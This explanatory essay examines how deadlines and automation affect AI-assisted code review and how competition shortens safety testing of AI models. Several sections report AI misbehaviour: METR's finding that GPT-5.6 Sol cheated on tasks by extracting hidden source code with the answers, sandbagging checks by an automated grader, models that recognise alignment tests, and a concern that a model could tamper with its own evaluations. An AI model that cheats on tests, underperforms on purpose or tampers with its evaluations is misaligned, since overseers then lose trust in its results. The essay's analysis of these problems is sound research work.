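A deadline may make things worse, because much of what reviewers do to protect themselves involves delay. They postpone vague pull requests, wait for authors to fix failing tests and block changes they can't verify. These habits are easy to defend in an ordinary week, when they only make a colleague wait longer. If the change has to ship on Friday, they can hold up a launch, and the reviewer may have to justify the delay to people who have never seen the code. The surveys could therefore overstate how strict reviewers would be under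 a deadline.

The effect could also be milder. Some developers Newman and colleagues interviewed already consider how close a deadline is when deciding what to review first, so urgent changes may get attention sooner while others wait. A team that stops accepting new features before a launch would also give its reviewers less to read. Whether that makes up for the lost time would depend on how early the team stops and whether managers enforce the cutoff when an important feature is late.

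## Whether automated reviewers keep checking as rigorous

An automated reviewer is an AI system that comments on pull requests or approves them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up, though their reviews may still have been better. When applied to code, the claim that automated checks save time without losing rigour has three parts: more changes get checked, the checks catch more of the defects, and people still read as carefully as before. Each part can be true while the others are false.

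A company can use its own records to count how many changes were checked. To learn whether the checks catch more defects, it has to know which ones they missed. The effect on human review is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what people do once they believe an automated reviewer has already read the code.

### More changes get checked

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

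The gain in coverage is smaller than it sounds, because people already reviewed 89% of pull requests at the start. By the end they reviewed 68%. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

The percentages don't show how much the total grew. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, or 310 for every 100 before. Of those 310, about 65 had a written human comment, up from 39, so people did more visible reviewing than before. No person reviewed about 99 of them, up from 11. Whether checking became more or less rigorous therefore depends mostly on how good the automated reviews of those 99 were.

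The decline affected both AI-written code and other code. When the researchers compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more human comments.

The company's quality measures didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and outages. The study also didn't measure time pressure, although a public target and a twelve-month limit may well have created some.

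Human review has held up better in the open-source AI projects from 224 organisations that Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. Human review seems to fall most where the volume is greatest. For 42 accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests, the share reviewed by people fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30%, or to about 40% in a fixed set of active projects.

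### Faster merges and fewer comments

Most of what companies publish about automated reviewers concerns speed and comments. In *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), who work at Atlassian, evaluated the tool the company uses on its own code. Over a year, it wrote more than 54,000 comments. Pull requests with its comments took a median of 14.35 hours to merge, 30.8% less than the 20.73 hours for those without. People wrote an average of 2.87 comments on them, 35.6% fewer than the 4.45 they wrote on the others.

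The two groups of pull requests may have differed in other ways, but weekly figures for the same repositories also fell after the tool was introduced, so the tool probably sped up merging. Neither figure measures defects, though. Fewer human comments could mean that the tool had already raised the problems people would have raised, or that people had stopped looking for them.

In the same study, the researchers also ran the tool on past pull requests that people had commented on. It made at least one comment that matched a human's in place and meaning in only 7% of them. This suggests that the tool did not replace a third of human comments by raising the same points first. It is weak evidence, though, because the matching rule was fairly strict, and an automated comment might lead a developer to rewrite code that a person would otherwise have questioned.

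Atlassian's developers changed the code in response to 38.7% of the automated comments and 44.45% of the human ones. This rate is closer to a measure of quality, because a code change suggests that somebody found the comment worth acting on. But *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns against reading such figures as counts of repaired defects. A developer can close a comment thread or accept a suggested edit without fixing the problem. The rate also leaves out defects the tool never mentioned.

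Anthropic's figures have the same gap. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's automated reviewer reports problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 problems, and in 31% of those with under 50. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. InfoQ (2026) adds that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool, which doesn't approve pull requests itself.

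A low rate of incorrect findings is valuable because developers soon ignore a tool that raises false alarms, but it doesn't show how many defects the tool misses. A reviewer that reported one real bug in every hundred and nothing else would score perfectly on this measure. The tool clearly finds problems that earlier reviews didn't mention. Still, the 46% of pull requests without substantive comments could be clean or contain defects that everyone missed.

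Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI researchers who describe how they work but give no figures. One barely looks at raw code any more. The other says staff have no real choice but to have a second copy of the model read what the first produced, and that this is recent.

Independent figures from public projects look less favourable. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. Those with comments only from automated reviewers merged 45.2% of the time, compared with 68.4% for those with comments only from people. The researchers also searched the automated comments for words about serious problems, such as crashes or security flaws. In 60% of the abandoned pull requests with only automated reviews, fewer than a third of the comments raised anything important.

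They conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but they examined comments only on abandoned pull requests, and those on merged ones might have been just as noisy. A lower merge rate isn't evidence of poor checking either, since a reviewer that stopped more bad code would also lower it. More likely, many of these pull requests failed because no person cared enough to respond.

### How many defects an automated reviewer misses

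Researchers have to test automated reviewers on code whose defects they already know, because nobody knows how many defects a company's everyday pull requests contain. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of a public benchmark, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong.

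These defects matter most for the automation claim because ordinary tests don't catch them. The reviewing models could read the surrounding code and write and run their own tests, but they couldn't access the internet or the official fix. Each model reviewed each change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers. The table shows the share of wrong changes each model accepted at the lowest and highest settings.

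| Reviewing model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Running an automated reviewer at low effort is like hurrying a human reviewer. A company that wants faster or cheaper reviews can weaken its automated reviewer by changing this one setting, and the approvals will look the same as before. The savings would be very small, since the Opus reviews cost about nine cents each on average. For Opus, medium effort was nearly as good as high effort, accepting about two percentage points more of the wrong changes.

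Even the best setting, Opus at high effort, accepted almost half of the wrong changes. Suppose 1,000 changes have passed their tests and 167 of them are wrong, the share Shen and colleagues calculate for Django changes in the benchmark. Opus at high effort would accept about 75 of the wrong changes. It would also accept about 760 of the correct ones if it rejected them at the 9% average rate across all models and settings. Review would therefore cut the share of wrong changes from 17% to 9%. That makes the reviewer worth having, but a company that relied on it alone would still ship many mistakes.

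The true miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks. A reviewer could reasonably have accepted those changes. Without them, the experiment no longer shows a clear benefit from high effort. It also had no human reviewers for comparison, and people might have missed just as many.

Models do better when they know what to look for. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this with 89 pieces of AI-generated code that contained security flaws, each confirmed by mathematical proof. The model that had written the code was asked to look for security problems in it and correctly called it vulnerable in 70 cases, a miss rate of 21.3%. However, all 89 pieces were flawed, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have missed none.

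Both experiments measured how well machines review AI-generated code. Neither involved a deadline or a person working alongside the machine.

### Whether people still look for themselves

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows bad advice, such as changing code that was already right, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Omission errors are the greater danger in code review, because a person who sees ten comments can easily assume there were only ten problems.

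*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) reports an experiment relevant to omission errors. The researchers planted 48 problems in twelve small programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation. Then 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carried out 72 reviews. They had no help in a third of the reviews and started from a review written by GPT-4 in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, and the researchers told them an AI had written it.

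The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help. They reported more problems in total, 11.8 against 7.7, but the additional ones tended to be minor. As a group, they also commented on fewer different lines of code, 371 against 484 for the unaided developers.

Developers who received the complete list usually reported everything on it, so the quality of their final review depended largely on the review they were given. A current model would probably have improved the final reviews by finding more problems than GPT-4 did, without the developers searching any more of the code themselves.

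The AI reviews didn't save time, even when they were complete, because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The shorter merge times at Atlassian are consistent with this, since they include the hours that a pull request spends waiting. Still, the finding makes it less plausible that a reviewer with an AI's notes can do the same job in half the time. If a deadline forces her to try, she is most likely to skip the search for problems that the notes leave out.

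The developers in this experiment were under no time pressure, and the programs were mostly human-written and at most 528 lines long. People might rely on a machine even more when a change is large, unfamiliar and due today, or less when a mistake would harm users, which was not a concern here.

#### Ten seconds to decide

One medical experiment did combine AI advice with time pressure. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. The experts judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

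The researchers counted how often bad advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement, meaning one on the right side of the 25% threshold that a certain genetic test requires. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7%), so time pressure didn't make this error more common.

The countdown made people rely more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, the average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. In the cases where bad advice had overturned a correct judgement, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Those two error averages come from only 19 cases each, too few to show whether time pressure makes the errors worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports the same 38 errors in 560 judgements, so it doesn't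 seem to be independent confirmation.

The AI's advice helped overall, as the average error under the countdown was 15.3 percentage points without it and 12.2 with it. Relying on a machine that is usually right can be sensible for someone in a hurry. But when the advice moved someone across the 25% threshold, the move was in the wrong direction 38 times and in the right direction 29 times.

This experiment is only a rough guide to code review. It measured commission errors, whereas the main worry with code is omission, and judging an image in ten seconds is very different from following the logic of a program. The AI was an image detector that could not explain itself, whereas a language model can argue convincingly for a wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown. Code reviewers' pressure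 also normally comes from a backlog. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but so would a doubled workload without any automated reviewer, and the records are not enough to distinguish between them.

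### What a person and a machine miss together

If people stayed as careful as before, adding an automated reviewer would always help, because a defect would have to get past both of them. The size of the benefit depends on whether they tend to miss the same defects. The share that both miss is

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

where m₁ is the share of defects that the person misses, m₂ is the share that the machine misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is zero, a defect that the machine missed is no harder than any other for the person to find. If r is positive, the defects that escape one of them are more likely to escape the other.

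Suppose the person misses 40% of defects and the machine misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of defects. If r is 0.4, the second part of the formula adds 0.4 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 9 percentage points, so both miss about 21%. That is still only about half of what the person misses alone.

If the person relaxes because a machine has already read the code, and her miss rate rises to 70%, she and the machine together miss 29% of defects, with r still at 0.4. The table also shows what happens if coding agents raise the number of defects from 100 to 150, for instance by writing 50% more code.

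| Who checks the code | r | Share missed | Escaped from 100 defects | Escaped from 150 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person alone | – | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Machine alone | – | 30% | 30 | 45 |
| Careful person and machine | 0 | 12% | 12 | 18 |
| Careful person and machine | 0.4 | 21% | 21 | 31 |
| Relaxed person and machine | 0 | 21% | 21 | 32 |
| Relaxed person and machine | 0.4 | 29% | 29 | 44 |

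Before the company adopted AI, 40 defects escaped review. Afterwards, with an automated reviewer that catches 70% of defects and a person who still approves every change, 44 escape. Review now catches a larger share of defects, but the company produces more code, so more defects reach users. Even more would escape without the automated reviewer, so it didn't cause the increase. But users are still worse off than before, despite the claim that automating review involves no loss of rigour.

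In this example, the machine alone would let 45 defects through, and the relaxed person catches only one of them. r can't go much above 0.4 here, because the two together can't miss more defects than the machine misses by itself. The result is sensitive to r. At 0.2, only 38 defects would escape, slightly fewer than before. At 0.4, the company at least breaks even if the person's miss rate stays below about 59%.

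The 30% miss rate may be too low for the subtlest defects. If the machine misses 45%, as Opus did at high effort in the Django experiment, and r is 0.4, a careful person and the machine together miss about 28%. A relaxed person and the machine together miss 41%, so a company would be no better off than with one careful person alone, even if the number of defects hadn't grown.

#### Applying the formula to an experiment

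The experiment by Tufano and colleagues is a rough test of which assumptions are realistic. Developers working alone found about 50% of the planted problems, and the GPT-4 reviews contained 42%. If the two had been independent and the developers had stayed careful, together they should have missed 0.5 × 0.58 = 29% and found 71%, but they found 50%.

The shortfall may have occurred because GPT-4 found only problems that the developers would have found anyway, which would put r at about 0.85, the highest value possible with these miss rates. Or the developers may have mostly stopped searching. They added only about eight percentage points to GPT-4's 42%, which is one in seven of the problems it had missed. Both explanations may be partly right, but the second fits better with the finding that people with an AI review stayed close to the lines it mentioned. The calculation mixes averages with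 medians and comes from a small experiment, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable.

#### When one model writes and reviews

The formula also applies when both checks are automated. A coding agent usually checks its own work before it submits a pull request, so the remaining defects are the ones it missed. An automated reviewer that runs on the same model is likely to have learned from the same examples and to misread an ambiguous request in the same way. It may therefore miss the same defects, which would make r high. Chowdhury and colleagues note that automated reviewers often review code from the same provider's agents.

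*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models are wrong, they tend to be wrong in the same way. This tendency was substantially stronger among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also stronger among more accurate models, which suggests that better reviewers will miss fewer defects but will have more of their misses in common.

Buying the reviewer from a different company may not make errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models as judges of other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two papers used different tasks and measures, and neither measured code review.

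Models can catch their own mistakes, though. In the experiment with proven security flaws, they found most of the flaws they had written once instructed to look. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared Claude and OpenAI's Codex as reviewers of their own and each other's drafts. Self-review had opposite results for the two models. The paper's most plausible explanation is that Claude had already caught most of what a second reading could find, while Codex had left more to correct. If so, a second check by the same model helps most when the first was hasty.

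### Whether to end human review of most code

The joint-miss calculation lends some support to Monperrus's case for ending human review of most code. If a tired reviewer stops only one extra defect in 150, the company gets very little in return for paying her salary and making every developer wait. Human review isn't a very high standard either. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers working without AI missed half of the planted problems, even though the programs were small and there was no deadline.

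Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described AI adoption as a series of steps. Bodkin and colleagues report that he places Anthropic at a step where reviews are automatic and people intervene only for exceptions, and that he sees it moving towards one where agents start most of the work.

Supporters of ending most human review can also point out that no disaster has followed where people review less. At the company with the doubling target, reverts per developer grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, and the changes that Meta's automated system merged caused few incidents. But reverts capture only problems that somebody noticed quickly, and Meta's system handled only changes it judged safe. Neither result shows what would happen if a company stopped reading most of its code, including the difficult parts.

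The calculation can also support the opposite conclusion. A relaxed reviewer adds almost nothing, but a careful one cuts the escaped defects from 45 to 31, even when r is 0.4. On this view, the problem is that reviewers have too much to read, and they should get less to read and more time to read it. But careful reviewing takes time that reviewers may not have. At a company with three times as many pull requests and only 50% more reviewers, a rule that people must approve everything will mostly produce quick approvals.

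Bodkin and colleagues give a different reason for keeping people involved, which applies especially to companies that build AI. If nobody at the company understands the code that trains and tests its models, nobody is likely to notice when an AI system has cut corners or done something it was told not to do. A flaw in that code can end up in the next model, where it is hard to remove and may be impossible to detect. Finding more defects per hour doesn't solve this, because people still wouldn't understand the code.

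They don't think that compulsory approval solves it either, and call approval without comprehension "meaningless". Instead, they propose that independent auditors select pieces of work and require the people responsible to explain that work without AI help. Work that the team can't explain would have to stop until somebody understands it. Nobody has yet shown that such audits work. They could suit teams under time pressure because they check only a sample, so the effort doesn't have to grow in step with the amount of code.

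Even Monperrus wants people to review the riskiest changes, which they need practice to do well. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were afterwards worse at reading code and finding bugs in it than those who learned it without AI. An engineer who reads only a few changes a month may be badly prepared to review a risky one. A company could have people review some ordinary changes for practice, but a manager is likely to cancel that work before a launch.

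*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* takes a middle position, in which agents do much of the reviewing and people keep the important decisions. This preserves accountability. In experiments by Mosier and colleagues in 1996, people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and showed less automation bias. But a person who decides based on an agent's report can still make omission errors, because she can question what is in the report but will see what it leaves out only if she opens the code.

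Monperrus would keep human review for some code, and his critics don't defend approvals that nobody has thought about, so they differ mainly over how much code is safe to leave to machines. That depends on whether a company can tell in advance which changes are risky, and on how often its automated reviewer misses the most harmful defects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests where review agents fail, so that people can spend their time on those changes. An average miss rate isn't enough for this, because a reviewer that catches 90% of all defects could still miss most of the serious ones.

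Deadlines make it less reliable to sort changes by risk. If a low-risk change can merge in minutes and a high-risk one has to wait two days for a human reviewer, every author with a launch on Friday has a reason to describe her change as low risk, and managers have a similar reason to count more changes as low risk. Error rates a company measured in a quiet month may then no longer apply, because riskier code is going through automated review.

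## Competition between AI companies and the time given to safety testing

Code reviewers are short of time mainly because there is so much code. People who test whole models before release more often have a launch date to meet, and company leaders may have chosen that date with a competitor in mind.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Two months later, three anonymous people told the Washington Post that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. According to the article, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun.

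A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that these tests took a single week. He said a week was enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. A spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't cut corners and would allow more time in future. The article doesn't mention any danger that the testers missed, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

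The preparedness team had prepared for the short week by holding dry runs and having human evaluators ready in different cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the new one turned out to be alarming. This let the company keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed, but a fallback helps only if testers notice the problem in time. The team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that studies the results and advises the leaders, that the board would have little time for its analysis.

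Testing also took place before and after that week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the company's account of the model's tests, reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on various versions from early March 2024, about two months before the launch, to late June, several weeks after it. Some of the later work may have been on multimedia features that OpenAI told the Post it had delayed for safety reasons.

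The article blames OpenAI's leaders for the date but doesn't establish that a rival influenced their choice.

### From months to days

In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testers' time from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had up to six months. It also quotes a person familiar with the testing of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release: "because there is more demand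 for it, they want it out faster".

The sources also criticised what OpenAI had tested. To learn how much a model could help a determined criminal, testers can train it further on specialised data, such as biology research, and see what it can then do. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. It had also run some tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and then kept developing the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

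OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its testing more efficient, but it did not deny that testing had become shorter. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required the extra training.

The point about checkpoints may well be right for a version saved just before release, but versions can differ. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing versions from throughout the model's training. Some did better on tests about chemical and biological weapons, and others on tests about hacking or working autonomously. Anthropic counted the highest score from any version and also tested the version it planned to release. Testing early saves time at the end, provided someone also tests the version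 that is released.

GPT-4's six months of testing is also a questionable baseline for o3. The cut from 180 days to seven is a schedule compression of 0.96 only if o3 needed as much testing as GPT-4. Testers in 2023 had to work out what to test for, and later testers could reuse much of what they built.

### What automation can speed up

Cutting testing from six months to a week leaves about 4% of the original time. When testing happens one step at a time, automation alone can explain that cut only if machines can now quickly do nearly all the work that took up the six months.

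Running fixed tests is work of this kind. A company can put thousands of questions to many copies of a model overnight and score the answers automatically. AI can also read the results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of how it looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded 1,000 records of tests for dangerous abilities, and a researcher reviewed the grades of those it flagged. At ten minutes per record, a person would need about four working weeks to read them all. But a researcher who looks only at flagged records can't catch sandbagging that the grader missed. People who rely on an automated code reviewer can make the same omission error.

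Other parts of testing need people and calendar time. Anthropic ran an expert trial to measure whether a model helps someone plan a biological attack. Participants made plans with the model's help, and Anthropic examined the mistakes in those plans. Even if the model works 20 times faster, the participants in such a trial can't.

Suppose a thorough safety evaluation takes 40 days of fixed tests and 20 days of expert work. If automation cuts the fixed tests to two days, the evaluation takes 22 days. A company that allows only a week has five days left for the expert work, so it must drop three quarters of it or find four times as many experts. Extra experts help only when they can divide the work, which they can't do when each experiment's design depends on the result of the one before.

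Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one of Anthropic's hacking tests, and the company concluded that its existing tests could no longer track progress in that area. The model's scores had also roughly reached the point where Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that it might automate the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic therefore relied more on staff impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do that job. Reviewing stronger models takes more human judgement, which is harder to speed up than the quick benchmarks that can be enough for weaker ones.

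#### When the result needs explaining

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models can work on their own, had trouble interpreting its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reported in June that the model had cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

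| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Running the same tests faster would have produced the same unclear results sooner, because people had to discover the cheating, decide what it meant and look for other evidence. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

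Results from another tester, Apollo Research, were also hard to interpret. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be undergoing an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model either recognised tests less often or was less likely to say so. A company that saw only the lower figure might take it as good news.

OpenAI's automation claim is therefore believable for fixed tests and for a first reading of the results. It would be more convincing if the company published how many days of expert work went into testing o3 and how many went into testing GPT-4.

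### Models that help to test themselves

AI can also write and repair the code that runs the tests. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4.6 system card that it used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation tools, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". It warns that while development schedules stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. This is one of the few documented cases that combine time pressure, AI-generated code and a safety check, though Anthropic didn't measure how many errors got through.

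Anthropic has said it worries that a model with harmful goals could tamper with the tests meant to expose it. It didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, arguing that the model's training was unlikely to produce such goals and that it had found no evidence of them. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that Anthropic acknowledges the circularity of relying on such tests but doesn't resolve it. The objection is fair against the argument that no evidence was found, because some of that evidence would have had to come from the same tests. It is weaker where Anthropic used outside testers or examined the model's internal workings.

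A model without harmful goals could still spoil a test by making an ordinary mistake while repairing a scoring program. An engineer in a hurry might approve the change because the program runs again. A second reader who understood the code would guard against both problems.

Similar concerns arose with later models. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment for Opus 4.7. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes Mythos Preview's comment that the assessment "was assembled under real time pressure". According to All Things How, Anthropic said it broadly agreed with the review. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that when the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. A deadline makes it less likely that a person will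 find a problem that both models miss.

### What outside testers have said

Outside testers have less reason than a company's staff to want a launch to go ahead. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Evaluation reports*, but it depends on companies for early access to their models. The access has varied a good deal, even at OpenAI:

- In September 2024, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the abilities of o1-preview.
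- For GPT-4.5 in February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint a week before release.
- For o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, METR had a "relatively short time" and used only simple tools to help the models act, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.
- For GPT-5 in August 2025, METR had access four weeks before release.

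The o3 evaluation supports part of the Financial Times story with a statement from a named organisation. A short test of this kind gives a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because testers get better work out of it as they try different instructions and tools. A user with more time may get further than the testers did.

Within six months, METR's time with a new OpenAI model rose from one week to four weeks for GPT-5, so testing periods didn't shrink steadily. Other testers may have had less time. Mowshowitz, who had earlier criticised OpenAI for its short tests, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that outside testers of Anthropic's models now also got only days, with a month or two between releases.

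More time doesn't help much if testers can't see what they need or publish what they find. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's raw reasoning and test both the final version and a "railfree" one. But OpenAI had to approve the published report, and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

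METR also tried a different arrangement in early 2026, when it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave it more non-public information and had no right to approve the final report. They could still redact confidential details or withdraw silently before the end. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

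For risks from misaligned models, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than testing a single model at its release. One advantage is that no launch has to wait for the result, so there is much less reason to rush. The drawback is that a company can release a model between assessments.

### Why a cautious company might still hurry

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled why teams might cut precautions even if they all fear a disaster. The teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. The model uses these quantities:

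- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of capability. When it is low, a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions.
- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

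Each team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of safety precautions, s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

Take two bitter rivals, with e and µ both equal to 1, who don't know how capable either of them is. At first, both choose complete safety, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. The cut also makes a disaster slightly more likely if it wins, which costs it 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The cut pays, so the team makes it, and its rival reasons in the same way. They stop when the gain no longer exceeds the cost,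 at

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

which is 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5 in this example. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, because both made the same cuts, but the winner now has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Each team's chance of building a successful AI has fallen from 50% to 25%. Both would have done better if neither had cut anything, much as in Austin's model of developers who take shortcuts.

The table gives the chance of disaster in several cases, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

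| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is always safer when there is less enmity between teams, and when skill matters more than risk-taking. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

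Surprisingly, knowledge about capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. The closer the race, the less careful the leader is. Public league tables of AI models could therefore increase the danger when they show that several companies are almost level.

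#### Objections to the race model

Armstrong and colleagues point out several simplifications in their model. Real teams have only a vague idea of one another's abilities and don't all dislike each other equally. They also adjust their behaviour over time, while the model goes straight to the final result.

A reader commenting in *AI arms race* questions the assumption that safety slows a team down, because an AI may have to be at least partly safe to work in the real world. If so, some precautions would raise a team's score. Companies would then skip only the precautions that customers don't notice, which probably include tests for rare catastrophic abilities. The same discussion includes a suggestion to add a government regulator to the model.

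The model also has only one race, which ends when somebody wins. AI companies release one system after another, and a company that harms its customers may lose the next round. Repeated releases also let companies see whether their rivals are cutting back on safety testing and respond. This objection would matter less if an early lead allowed a company to pull further ahead with each release.

Finally, s does not measure how long a company tests its model. A company that tests for three days and then restricts what its model may do might be safer than one that tests for three months and ignores the results. Nobody knows the values of e and µ for real companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model explains why a company whose leaders sincerely worry about disaster might still hurry, but it isn't evidence that any company did.

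### Rules that depend on what rivals do

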